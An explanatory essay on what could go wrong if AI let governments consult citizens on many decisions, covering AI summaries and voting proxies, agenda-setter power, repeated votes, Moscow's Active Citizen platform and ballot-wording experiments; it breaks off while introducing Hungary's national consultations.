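# What can go wrong when AI lets governments consult citizens on thousands of decisions

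## How AI could let governments consult citizens all the time

Frequent consultation means asking the public about many decisions throughout the year, with artificial intelligence (AI) doing much of the asking, reading or even answering. No government does this yet. Its proponents point out that governments consult rarely, and on few decisions, because citizens lack the time to follow every public decision and officials lack the time to read what citizens send them. AI might reduce the time both groups need.

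Governments already consult citizens in several ways. In a referendum, the electorate votes on a specific question, such as a treaty or a change to the constitution. The law requires some referendums, and an authority, a minority in parliament or a group of voters may request others, according to the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). A citizens' initiative (Americans usually say "ballot initiative") lets people who collect enough signatures put their own proposal to the vote. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on which ones to fund from a set part of the public budget. The ordinary public consultation, in which a ministry or council publishes questions, collects written replies and then makes the decision itself, is much more common than any of these.

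If no proposal passes, the current policy stays in force. If one passes, its effect depends on whether the result is binding or advisory. The authorities must carry out a binding result, while an advisory (or consultative) one only informs the people who decide. The Council of Europe's code also recognises an intermediate case, in which the vote only obliges the executive to put a draft before parliament. The Venice Commission, the body of constitutional lawyers that adopted the code, wants the constitution or the law to specify which kind a referendum is, because people cannot cast an informed vote without knowing what effect it will have.

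### Three ways of using AI

Proposals for frequent consultation differ in how much of the citizen's role they give to AI. In the mildest version, people still answer every question themselves, and AI makes answering less work. In Massachusetts, for example, where more than 6,000 bills come before the legislature each year, a nonprofit platform called MAPLE uses AI to summarise bills and label them by topic, so that residents can find the ones they care about and comment. Bogotá has a chatbot, available on WhatsApp, that guides residents through the city's participation website. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes both cases. It is the central chapter of a 2026 review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

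In a more ambitious version, AI interviews citizens, who talk or write freely, then transcribes and translates their replies and summarises them by theme. This could make large consultations easier for politicians to use. France's Great National Debate of 2019 drew 1.5 million participants, and *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2023), argues that the raw material from earlier mass exercises of this sort overwhelmed politicians, who then ignored it. Most current systems do only some of these tasks. Lugano, in Switzerland, used an IBM system in 2019 to collect and transcribe about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles. The Finnish government is testing AI to help analyse the records of its National Dialogues, which people run in groups of 6 to 25. The OECD sorts current tools into nine types, none of which is an interviewer as such.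 The nearest are chatbots that answer questions and software that chairs a discussion.

An AI proxy predicts a citizen's answer and may submit it for them. Some papers call it a "digital twin". *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes the purest version, in which every citizen has an AI delegate that reads and votes on every bill. Each citizen decides how much freedom to give their delegate and when to step in.

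These versions give the government different kinds of evidence about public opinion. If a million people read an AI summary of a bill and then vote, the government learns their opinions, though these may be badly informed. Votes cast by AI proxies are only predictions of what people think, and how often they are right has to be measured separately.

### The case for asking more often

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that voters send their representatives "coarse" signals through elections. A campaign focuses on a few issues, and the winner claims a mandate, then guesses what voters want on everything else from polls, social media and a few conversations.

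An election gives only a coarse picture of what citizens want. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers, but a voter with two parties to choose from can pick only one of two. Someone who likes one party's tax policy and the other's schools policy cannot say so on the ballot paper, and neither party can tell afterwards which of the ten positions earned the vote. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes parties and candidates as bundles of proposals. Bundling spares citizens the work of judging each proposal separately, but nothing guarantees that the bundles on offer suit the people choosing between them.

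Ballot initiatives let voters decide issues separately, but Schneier and Sanders think they do it clumsily. The voter gets a fixed text and two possible answers. A popular idea can fail because of a badly drafted clause, and its supporters may wait years for another try, whereas legislators can amend a bill, trade concessions and vote again. Schneier and Sanders imagine AI changing this in steps. First, an AI assistant that explains the measures could make it manageable to vote more often, on ballots with hundreds of items. "Far more speculatively", they write, voters might authorise AI proxies to vote for them. Officials could then poll the public continuously and offer elaborate menus of options instead of yes and no. A proxy would consult the voter only when the person's past votes and conversations didn't make the answer clear. The final step would be a legislature of millions of proxies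 that debate and vote on bills.

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, had argued much of this in his 2018 TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, calling the idea "augmented democracy". He used the 114th US Congress to show how many decisions direct democracy could involve. By his figures, the House considered more than 6,000 bills in two years and the Senate more than 3,000, or nearly 90 a week in total, and over 300 became law. Most bills die without a vote, so the three or so a week that passed are probably a fairer measure of what citizens would have to decide. That is still far more than any national electorate votes on now.

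In *Augmented Democracy*, his page of questions and answers, Hidalgo writes that cities and parliaments have already tried online voting. Madrid's platform, Decide Madrid, let residents allocate €30 million in one round, but in a city of millions, only a few proposals ever got more than a few dozen votes. The Chilean Senate used its "Senador Virtual" site to put simple questions about pending bills to the public for more than a decade, and each bill drew a few thousand votes. Hidalgo concludes that the obstacle was people's limited time and limited "cognitive bandwidth" rather than communication. More ways of voting do not increase people's time or bandwidth.

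In rough outline, Hidalgo's remedy would let each citizen create an avatar and give it data, including answers to questionnaires, corrections when it guesses wrong and, if the citizen agrees, reading habits, purchases or social media activity. The citizen would then pick a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, with the option to switch at any time. The algorithm would combine the personal data with the text of a bill to predict the citizen's vote. Users could let the avatar act without asking, require it to ask every time, or choose a setting in between. To keep any one company from owning the system, Hidalgo would let people store their data wherever they like, much as they choose an email provider.

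The experiments he proposed were unofficial and non-binding, to be run by universities, libraries or nonprofits, and he said that the software of the time could not produce competent digital twins. Large language models have since made such twins more feasible. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues built twins from off-the-shelf models, using the choices that Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of policies in 2022. The twins predicted individual choices better than a rule assuming that people back whatever their own side's candidate proposes. People's preferences evidently do not fully follow party lines, which supports the complaint about bundles at least as much as it supports the remedy.

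AI proxies could also make political participation more equal. In his talk, Hidalgo said that median turnout over the previous 30 years was 67% in presidential elections and 42% in European Parliament elections, and that 24% of New Yorkers had voted in their latest mayoral election. Schneier and Sanders add that less affluent people often take part less, even in direct votes. A proxy would always vote, so the gap might close if everyone had an equally good one. That is far from certain, as Schneier and Sanders acknowledge, because a proxy might misinterpret its owner's views, lean towards those of the company that built it, or be hacked.

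Schneier and Sanders's most basic worry, for which they cite Aristotle, is that people may form their political preferences by learning, talking and arguing. If so, a citizen who has never thought about a water bill has no preference about it for a proxy to find, and a citizen who leaves everything to the proxy may never form one. If people already have preferences and the only difficulty is finding out what they are, better tools for doing so are purely a benefit. The whole case for proxies therefore probably depends on which view is right. The worry applies much less to AI that helps people read and answer for themselves.

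Lavi assumes that engineers will fix the technical faults and asks what would still worry us. She names populism, privacy and power, and considers power the most serious. A central authority would have to build the system and then give up its power to it. Lavi has no real answer to this, saying only that a model nobody develops will certainly never be used. Frequent advisory consultation avoids the problem because the government still makes the decisions, but this also leaves it free to ignore what citizens say.

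### What exists in 2026

The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung give the widest view of current practice in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which gathers 50 cases from 22 countries by desk research. They warn that the findings do not generalise, so the cases show what kinds of use governments try better than they show how common each use is. They identify nine types of use: drafting information, making sense of large numbers of replies, translation, transcription, virtual assistants, moderation, facilitation of discussions, simulation, and the design of whole platforms. Making sense of replies, virtual assistants and translation are the most widespread.

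The cases are rather modest. Cambridge, in England, consulted residents in 2024 on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods, and its consultation team estimated that AI halved the time it spent analysing written comments. The European Commission used automatic translation to let people contribute to the Conference on the Future of Europe in any of the EU's 24 official languages. In Finland, more than 18,000 people reacted to one another's statements on Polis, a platform that maps where opinions cluster. According to the OECD, governments mostly adopt such tools ad hoc or as pilots, and local governments lead. In the review, agents that citizens own and that speak for them are only a future possibility.

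Nearly all of this consultation is advisory and occasional. A city or ministry opens a consultation on one subject, closes it some weeks later and decides. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, fewer than one person in three expected their government to adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation, and the share had fallen since 2021. The OECD says that AI cannot repair the weak link between participation and decisions. It also reports "consultation fatigue" where public bodies ask about overlapping matters without coordinating, and asking people several hundred times a year could make this worse.

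Ireland offers a well-documented example of an ordinary government consultation. It holds the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union from July to December 2026, and its government asked the public what the priorities should be. According to the Government of Ireland's *Summary Thematic Report*, the consultation ran from 5 November to 12 December 2025 and asked five open questions, with up to 500 words for each answer. Respondents filled in a Word document and emailed it back, following the instructions in the Government of Ireland's notice, *The Development of the Priorities and Policy Programme for Ireland's Presidency*. According to the notice, officials would consider all comments but did not intend to reply to individual submissions.

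The government received 484 submissions, 62% of them on the last day. Only 11.5% came from individuals, about 55 people in a country of over five million. Most of the rest came from NGOs, businesses, academics and representative bodies, many of them based outside Ireland. About 94% of respondents answered each of the first two questions, 85% answered the third and 77% answered the fourth. Officials attributed the decline to a mix of fatigue and overlapping questions. They summarised the answers and assigned each submission up to three themes, of which competitiveness was the most common. They mention no AI tool in their account of the method.

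Ministers also met business groups, unions and charities, and heard from a youth senate of 55 delegates. The Government of Ireland's *Pre-Presidency Stakeholder Consultations* credits all of these with helping to shape the programme, but readers can't tell from that how much the 484 submissions changed it. The submissions are weak evidence of what the public wants, though the exercise seems to have worked well enough as a way for organised groups to raise their points.

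### Which costs fall

AI would have saved Ireland's officials some reading, and it can save much more in larger consultations. The OECD reports that a British consultation with 30,000 responses needs, on average, 25 analysts for three months. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes how its tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the sorting. That is under two seconds per response, too little time to reread them all, though the team did review stakeholders' submissions by hand.

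Headline figures for the time AI saves can cover only one stage of the work. Planners in Greater Cambridge used a tool called PlanAI to cut the analysis of responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to the British housing ministry's post *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG Digital, 2026). When five more authorities tried it, some needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and rerun the tool until the output was usable. In Greater Cambridge's latest consultation, about 5% of respondents opted out of AI summaries, and staff analysed their responses in the traditional way.

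AI also reduces the work of putting questions to people and translating them, but it reduces the work of forming a view much less, if at all. Ireland's consultation page had 9,129 unique visits and produced 484 submissions. Some visitors surely came only to look, but trouble finding the page was plainly not what held people back. If a citizen thinks about each question for just ten minutes, 300 questions a year take 50 hours. That is more than a working week, and well beyond the attention people can give. A summary can shorten the reading, while a proxy can eliminate the 50 hours, but only because nobody then does the thinking.

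Checking the process is the other persistent burden. It looks manageable for officials, because at 22 hours each, 300 consultations would take about 6,600 hours, the work of perhaps four full-time staff. It is harder for everyone else. Weinberg (2026) points out in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that people who contribute to a large consultation have no easy way to see whether the AI summary reflects what they said. Weinberg also finds that public bodies lack enough of the staff, procurement rules and audit capacity they would need to oversee the tools they buy.

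A government that consulted the public all the time would face these two burdens at every stage. People have to choose which questions to ask and which to leave out, word them, and write the briefing. Officials have to decide how often to ask, how much to ask at once, and whom to ask. If proxies are to answer, officials also have to decide how far to trust them. They have to make sure that the answers come from real people and that the summaries are fair. Then they have to turn the answers on each issue into a decision, reconcile it with all the others, and, where the public is dividing up money, keep the total within the budget.

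## Choosing which questions the public is asked

The agenda-setter is whoever decides which questions and options go to the vote. In most consultations, including Ireland's, this is the government. An agenda-setter can often get the result it wants without tampering with votes. It can keep a subject off the list, or offer one option when the only alternative is worse. It can also make the main decision itself and ask people only about the details, or repeat a question until the answer suits it. It gains more power by slanting the wording and controlling the order of votes.

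Asking the public more often may strengthen some of these powers, and it doesn't weaken the others. Journalists and opponents can study every question when there are four referendums a year, but if there were a thousand, few people would notice that one was missing.

### One option and a bad fallback

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes what an agenda-setter gains from making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the biggest budget that a majority will accept. The official knows what voters want, and everybody votes. If the proposal fails, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no money at all.

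Suppose every voter has a favourite budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it, in either direction. The median voter is the one whose favourite is in the middle. Any increase she prefers to the fallback will pass, because everyone who wants to spend more than she does prefers it too. If she wants 100 and the fallback is 60, a "no" leaves the budget 40 below her favourite. She will therefore accept an increase to anything less than 40 above her favourite, so a proposal just under 140 passes. If the fallback is 20, a "no" leaves the budget 80 below her favourite, and a proposal just under 180 passes. In general, if she wants m and the fallback is a lower figure q, the setter can get almost 2m − q.

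The median voter gains almost nothing from having a vote, since she likes a budget of 140 no better than one of 60. Romer and Rosenthal call it paradoxical that a large majority may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking voters, because this increases the fallback budget. In the example, a guaranteed budget of 90 would keep the proposal below 110. They also warn that laws meant to curb spending by cutting every programme's funding to zero unless legislators renew it could raise spending on essential programmes.

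Not every setter wants as much money as possible. A setter who prefers 150 would ask for no more than that, even with a fallback of 20. Real voters may also mind overspending more than underspending, which lowers the largest amount they would approve. Even so, in the model, a worse fallback never reduces the amount the setter can get.

School budgets in Oregon offered a good test because officials in the 1970s could not choose their own fallback. State law set the amount each district could raise without a vote, using a formula that started from the district's spending in 1916. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts' proposals for the 1971–72 school year. It estimated that a fallback below about $211 per pupil was too little to keep the schools open, and that districts just under that line proposed about 14% more than districts just above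 it. The threat of closure was real, since some districts had closed their schools for months after losing a vote. Voters also behaved almost as if state grants to schools didn't exist, which made the fallback look worse than it was. This ignorance may have raised proposals by around 30%, about twice the effect of the threat.

Districts that spent little in 1916 may have differed in other ways, so a later change in the law gives better evidence. From 1987 to 1990 Oregon had a "safety net", which let a district that lost its vote spend at least as much as the year before, in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to threaten voters with the fallback budget. Agenda control also raises spending more in some districts than in others. In a study of 544 New York districts in 1975–76, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley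 found that large districts acted more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

All these votes were binding. In an advisory consultation the threat is weaker, because the government can still propose something in between if people say no. The danger returns when officials present their plan as the only alternative to doing nothing. In *When Voters Make Laws*, Garrett and McCubbins describe local votes in which people choose between overcrowded schools and a new bond issue they cannot amend. Offering several budgets, which AI should make easier to draft, would help, but much less if the same office wrote them all.

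### Asking again until the answer suits

A proposal with a 20% chance of passing will probably fail in a single vote. If the government puts it to a vote ten times, the chance that it fails every time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of passing at least once. Passing once may be enough for the government to get its way, especially if only the government can call a vote on repeal.

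The calculation assumes that the ten votes are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 20% reflects only the government's uncertainty about whether a majority agrees. If the same people vote the same way every time, all ten votes will have the same result, and the probability of the proposal ever passing stays at 20%. Real votes fall somewhere between these two cases, because turnout varies and people change their minds. A government that can choose when to hold each vote, or adjust the proposal after each defeat, might have a better than 89% chance of passing it.

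Oregon's districts could go back to the voters several times a year. Ladha and colleagues report that 69 of the 111 districts (62%) passed a budget on the first try, 25 of the remaining 42 (60%) on the second, 13 of the remaining 17 (76%) on the third, and the last four on the fourth. Most of the 42 districts that lost the first vote barely cut their proposals, if at all. Sixteen asked for exactly the same amount again, three asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2%.

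Ladha and colleagues suspect that more supporters turned out as the schools came closer to closing, and that some opponents changed sides. They cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget, then passed an identical one in a second vote in which more women with school-age children took part. Asking the same question again isn't always an abuse. The second Michigan vote had the higher turnout, so it may well have been the better measure of opinion.

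Game-theoretic results on whether a setter gains from being able to ask again are also mixed. Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, extend the setter model to two votes and let voters look ahead. The setter never does worse with two chances than with one, but far-sighted voters sometimes cancel the gain, and sometimes the voters benefit too. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a proposer who doesn't know what the other side will accept. If the other side is patient, it can sometimes take away most of the proposer's power by waiting, because the proposer can't promise not to make a better offer later. Under other conditions, the proposer does as well as if such a promise were possible. According to *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024), being able to revise a rejected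 offer can even hurt a setter who is confident from the start that voters will accept a lot.

The risk is greater when each vote changes the status quo for the next. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) show that an agenda setter who can tailor each proposal to the current status quo gets exactly the outcome they want, even when voters see it coming. Their model describes a legislature, and the result requires a wide range of possible policies, such as ways of dividing money. Still, a year of several hundred small public votes is closer to this model than to a single referendum.

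A waiting period bars a rejected proposal from another vote until a set time has passed. The Northern Ireland Act 1998, for instance, requires at least seven years between polls on leaving the United Kingdom. If a proposal has a 20% chance of passing each time and the votes are independent, a government that asks every month gets 48 tries in a four-year term and is almost certain to succeed. With a one-year wait, it gets four tries and a 59% chance of success. With a two-year wait, it gets two tries and a 36% chance.

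A waiting period before a rejected proposal can return protects mistaken rejections as well as sound ones. Somebody also has to judge whether a redrafted proposal is the same one, and because AI can produce new versions in seconds, that job probably needs an independent referee. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) proposes a different delay, between the day a citizens' initiative qualifies for the ballot and the day of the vote. This would give people time to debate, but it wouldn't limit how many times a proposal could be tried.

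### Moscow's Active Citizen

Measured by number of votes, Moscow has probably come closest to frequent consultation, though it did not use AI to ask the questions. The mayor's office launched Active Citizen, a website and phone app, in 2014. *Crowd Voting via Online Platforms as a Way of Citizens' Public Participation* (Arkhipova and Starshinova, 2021) reports that by May 2020 it had 3.24 million registered users, equal to about a quarter of the city's population, and had held 4,605 votes. In its busier years the city held around a thousand votes, many of them on district matters. A typical vote drew 20,000 to 40,000 people.

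*Digitalising City Governance in Russia* (Gritsenko and Indukaev, 2021) examined the 763 city-wide polls that Moscow reported between May 2014 and August 2019. The city alone chooses the subjects, the wording and the possible answers, and residents can't submit questions. Almost every poll lets people answer that experts should decide, but none lets them say they have no opinion. Voters earn points towards metro rides and museum tickets, which tempts them to vote on things they know nothing about.

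Gritsenko and Indukaev used a simple algorithm to sort the 75.6 million votes by what each poll could change, then checked the results by hand.

| What the poll was about | Example | Votes (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off events and services | Programme of a city festival | 23.8 | 31% |
| Permanent services | Opening hours of a health centre | 16.4 | 22% |
| Buildings and equipment | Site of a new public service office | 14.8 | 20% |
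| Names and symbols | Name of a metro line | 8.3 | 11% |
| Rankings | Best doctor or teacher | 7.1 | 9% |
| Rules | Permitted hours for noisy building work | 5.1 | 7% |

They judge most of the polls inconsequential. Polls on rules, which give residents the most direct way to shape life in the city, drew the fewest votes. The construction department has a budget of 525 billion roubles, but it put so little to the public that its polls drew fewer votes than those of a public services committee with a budget of 351 million roubles.

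Gritsenko and Indukaev compared the polls with more than 68,300 written appeals that residents sent to the city's legislature over five years, to find out which topics the polls left out. About 11% of the appeals concerned citizens' rights and law and order, subjects that never appeared on Active Citizen. Arts and culture made up 3% of the appeals but drew about 10% of the votes on the platform.

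The city also used the platform to ask about details after it had made the main decision. From 1 to 4 July 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, it asked where to use the name "Luhansk People's Republic", which belonged to a Russian-backed separatist territory in eastern Ukraine, but not whether to use it. *The Democratic Illusion through the Technological Illusion* (Estecahandy, 2023) reports that nearly 110,000 people voted. Of these, 57% chose a site near the British embassy, 14% one between the Lithuanian and Belgian embassies, and 11% one near the German consulate. Another 19% left the decision to specialists.

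About 81% of voters therefore picked a site, but that figure doesn't show how many Muscovites wanted the name at all, because opponents could only stay away or defer to the specialists. Estecahandy puts the number of registered users at 2.2 million, well below the 2020 count, so turnout was between 3% and 5% of users. In 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, the city had similarly asked which tree should represent Moscow on an avenue in Sevastopol. That poll drew 367,511 votes, more than any other that year.

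In 2017 the city used Active Citizen for a decision with much more at stake, the mayor's plan to demolish thousands of old blocks of flats and rehouse the owners. Under national law, demolition needed the agreement of a meeting attended by at least half of a building's owners. The city instead let people vote yes or no on the platform. It also wanted to set the default, and at first planned to count everyone who didn't vote as a yes, but it dropped that rule after criticism. One owner told Gritsenko and Indukaev that talking face to face had been essential to winning a majority against demolition.

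Some polls did give residents power, occasionally against the city's plans. In 2014 the education department asked parents to choose a single holiday timetable for all schools. Until then each school had set its own, so here too the main decision had been made before the vote. The votes split almost evenly between two timetables, and the department let schools choose between them. The newer one, with shorter and more frequent breaks, spread to almost half of Moscow's schools. A few years later the department tried to shorten those breaks without a vote. It backed down after more than 100,000 people signed a petition arguing that parents had voted for the system. Some neighbourhoods also used the platform to win the right to leave their lawns unmown.

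Muscovites could not easily vote out the officials who chose the questions, which limits how far the case applies to democracies. But a government can choose questions that suit it without being an autocracy. In 2025, Hungary, an EU member, took only weeks to organise Voks 2025, a non-binding vote on whether Ukraine should join the EU. According to Altman, the government used the vote to manufacture a mandate for the position it already held.

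### Letting citizens set the agenda

One answer is to let citizens choose the questions, so that the government can't keep a subject off the ballot if enough people want it there. In Switzerland, citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional change by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months, or on a law that parliament has just passed by collecting 50,000 within 100 days.

Organised groups can collect that many signatures much more easily than individuals can. Leemann (2011), in *When the Dog Walks the Owner?*, points out that Swiss parties have good reason to force votes on issues that split their rivals, particularly before elections. A referendum also brings free coverage in a country that bans political advertising on television and radio. Leemann looked for this behaviour across 426 bills and legislative proposals from around 1995 to 2005 and found no systematic evidence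 of abuse. The test covered only challenges to laws, so it doesn't show how parties use initiatives.

Altman expects AI to make initiatives much easier to launch. He says a language model can draft a legally sound one in seconds, and campaigns can use AI to find the people most likely to sign. He also fears that fake online supporters will make a campaign look like a mass movement. His case rests mostly on an imagined campaign in 2029. His claim about drafting is stronger than his claim about signatures, because 100,000 real people still have to sign, however good the targeting. If signatures also become cheaper to collect, a fixed threshold will let more questions through, and governments will face pressure to raise it.

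Signature drives also can't supply all the questions for a very long agenda. A thousand questions a year at the Swiss threshold would take 100 million signatures, or about 18 from each of the country's roughly 5.5 million voters. Unless the threshold were much lower, officials would still choose most of the questions.

Open platforms make it easier to raise a question by letting anyone post a proposal and collect support online. Getting a proposal noticed is then the hard part, as it was on Madrid's platform. Nobody reads every proposal, so the algorithm that ranks them largely determines which ones have a chance of gaining support.

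How often a site shows each proposal can determine which ones reach a vote. If a platform has 2,000 proposals and 50,000 users who each read 20, showing proposals at random gives each one about 500 readings. A proposal that half its readers like then gets 250 supporters. If the site shows another proposal to everybody, and only a fifth of them like it, it gets 10,000. With a threshold of 5,000 supporters, only the second proposal goes to a vote, even though a smaller share of its readers like it. Ranking by total support makes the problem worse, because early leaders stay at the top, where more people see them.

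A fairer rule would show every new proposal to a random sample of users and rank proposals by the share who back them. A sample of 500 would estimate that share to within about four percentage points, though only among the platform's users, who may not resemble the public. Someone would still have to merge near-duplicates, a job likely to go to AI, and choose which version to keep. Officials who vet proposals, as they do in participatory budgeting, have much the same power over what the public is asked.

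Another approach is to choose proposers at random. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) describes a procedure in which a randomly drawn citizen proposes an option, and everyone votes between it and the status quo. A second random citizen then proposes an alternative to the winner, and so on for a fixed number of rounds, with only the last winner taking effect.

In the earlier budget example, the median voter wants 100 and the fallback is 20. A first proposer who wants 150 could propose it and win. But if the next proposer wants 60 and proposes it, 60 will beat 150 because it is closer to 100, and the first proposer will end up 90 away from the budget she wanted. Had she proposed 100, no later proposal could have beaten it, and she would have missed by only 50. People with fairly moderate views therefore do best to propose what the median voter wants, and if opinion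 is reasonably balanced, two rounds are enough to reach it. A single official who controlled the agenda would have got almost 180.

The proof assumes that options lie on a single scale, that everyone votes, and that people know how opinion is distributed. Somebody also has to choose the subject before the procedure starts. For example, it can produce a fair budget for schools only after somebody has decided to ask the public about schools.

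### Records that would expose a slanted agenda

Publishing votes doesn't show which questions a government decided not to ask. Moscow keeps old polls online, publishes when and where people voted, and lets users check that the system counted their own vote. Activists and journalists have used the data to look for irregularities. In 2017 the city added a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes past entries hard to alter, but it doesn't record unasked questions either. Estecahandy points out that city hall controls the main copy, so the ledger can prove that nobody changed an entry later but not that the entry was true in the first place.

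The most useful record would therefore be a log of every formally proposed question, naming the office that accepted or rejected it and giving the reason. Officials can still keep an awkward question out of the log by never proposing it. To catch this, an outsider needs a register of the decisions the government took without consulting the public, and a list of what people care about from a source the agenda-setter doesn't control, such as petitions, complaints or letters to representatives. Gritsenko and Indukaev's comparison with residents' appeals shows how to use such a list.

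For each question put to a vote, the record should list all the options, the fallback, and the result of every earlier vote on the same subject. Outsiders could then count how often people were offered "no change" and how many tries each successful proposal took.

The Oregon research suggests two statistical checks. The first is whether officials ask for more where the fallback is worse. The second is whether their proposals keep winning narrowly, because an official who asks for the most that voters will accept should win with just over half the vote. Support in Oregon's first-round votes averaged about 53%. A narrow win can also mean that the public is divided, so the second check is weak without the first.

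On an open platform, the operator would need to publish the ranking rule, every change to it, and the number of times users saw each proposal. A researcher could then calculate what share of readers backed each proposal and identify those that few people saw but a large share of their readers backed.

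## Wording the questions and briefing the people who answer

Once a question is on the agenda, somebody has to word it and explain the subject to people who may never have thought about it. Whoever does either job has some influence over the result. That influence seems to be strongest on subjects people know little about, and with several hundred questions a year, nobody can know much about most of them.

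### How wording changes answers

A question about changing a law can describe the current law or leave it out. Barber, Gordon and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*. They took five policies that affect the rights of minority groups and wrote three ballot questions about each. One didn't mention the current law, one said that the right did not exist and asked whether to grant it, and one said that it did exist and asked whether to remove it. Respondents got a version at random, so any large difference between the groups had to come from the wording. Presenting one side as the status quo changed the vote by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the least informed people were the most affected.

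The average combines very different results for different policies. The table, taken from the online appendix to *Status quo bias in ballot wording*, gives the share of people who took the side of the right. The bottom row also includes a fifth policy, same-day voter registration.

| Policy | Told the right doesn't exist | Told nothing | Told the right exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by people under guardianship for mental illness | 39% | 59% | 58% |
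| High-stakes gambling on tribal land | 71% | 77% | 84% |
| Medical marijuana | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Same-sex marriage | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| All five policies | 70% | 78% | 76% |

Wording decided which side won on voting by people under guardianship, but it made almost no difference on same-sex marriage, probably because most people had already made up their minds. The status quo doesn't explain all of the gaps, however. The neutral question about guardianship referred to "mental illness" and the other two to "severe mental illness", so the fair comparison is between the other two, at 39% and 58%. In the gambling questions, one version proposed allowing high-stakes gambling and another proposed banning all gambling, which is harsher. The respondents were also younger and more liberal than Americans in general, though weighting the sample to match the population barely changed the results.

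In *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, Robinson and Warshaw (2023) tested status quo wording on four other policies, including background checks for gun buyers and parental consent for abortion, to find out why ballot results differ from opinion polls on the same issue. The wording probably explained some of the gap, but not all of it, and it didn't always push answers in the expected direction. An official therefore can't rely on it to sway answers every time, and an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting six points.

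The label on a policy can matter even more. In the US General Social Survey in the 1980s, no more than about a quarter of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", but more than six in ten said so about "assistance to the poor". The two phrases don't mean quite the same thing, since "welfare" suggests particular programmes, but a government that wants to cut or expand those programmes can choose the phrase that suits it.

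Saying what a tax will pay for also raises support. In Pike County, Missouri, 80% of voters rejected a waste charge that would have cost the average payer about $3 a year. A year later, 58% of voters in Kearney City, also in Missouri, approved one of $21 a year. The Pike County text promised vaguely to spend the money on development projects, while the Kearney text mentioned waste disposal and kerbside recycling. The two places may simply have had different voters, so *You Want To Spend My Money How?* (Braidwood, 2016) also tested the effect in two experiments, one with 341 students and one with 689 students and online volunteers. In one test, people saw one of two 53-word proposals for the same waste fee, only one of which explained what the fee would fund. Overall, people were more likely to support the specific proposals, and more certain about how the government would spend the money.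 Being specific isn't necessarily manipulation, because it gives people more information, but it becomes manipulation if officials describe the benefits of the proposals they like and leave the others vague.

Complicated wording also leads some people to vote for the side they oppose. In the marijuana experiment, for example, supporters who were told that the right existed had to vote "no" to keep it. If one voter in ten on each side gets this wrong, 95% support turns into 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, which is what the experiment found. But the same error rate would have cut support for same-sex marriage from 81% to about 75%, and it didn't fall, so confusion is at best part of the explanation. Random mistakes pull every result towards 50%, so they shrink a majority but don't reverse it unless one side's supporters make many more mistakes than the other's.

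### What campaigns can correct

In these experiments, people answered on the spot, without a campaign from which to learn who supported or opposed the proposal. A real campaign can weaken the effect of wording. In 2008, supporters of California's Proposition 8 collected signatures under the title "Limit on Marriage". The state's supreme court then legalised same-sex marriage, and the attorney general retitled the measure "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry". The measure still passed, with about 52% of the vote.

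Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?*, tested different titles for Proposition 8 and for a Colorado measure on public funding of abortions, and varied whether people saw endorsements. Braidwood reports that both changed support, but that the titles mattered much less to people who had seen the endorsements. People who know which side their party or church is on have less need to rely on the ballot's wording.

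Politicians still fight over wording. In Pennsylvania in 2021, Republican legislators wanted voters to limit the governor's emergency powers, but the state administration wrote the ballot questions. The Republicans called the wording biased, according to the Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Ballot Initiatives*. Voters narrowly approved both changes, but the margin might have been larger with friendlier wording.

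Endorsements help only if somebody makes them and voters hear about them. Parties and newspapers won't take sides on most of 300 questions a year, so the effects of wording in frequent consultation will probably be closer to those in experiments without a campaign. Officials could cheaply print each party's recommendation beside the question, but people might then just follow their party and give the government little new information.

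### Hungary's national consultations

Outside information also helps less when the government writes the questions and the briefing and then announces the results. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until 2026, the government regularly sent voters advisory questionnaires that it called "national consultations". In May 2015 it sent eight million voters 12 questions on immigration and terrorism, with a postage-free envelope for replies by 1 July, according to The Orange Files' *National Consultation on Immigration and Terrorism*. The government estimated the cost at 960 million forints, or about €3.1 million.

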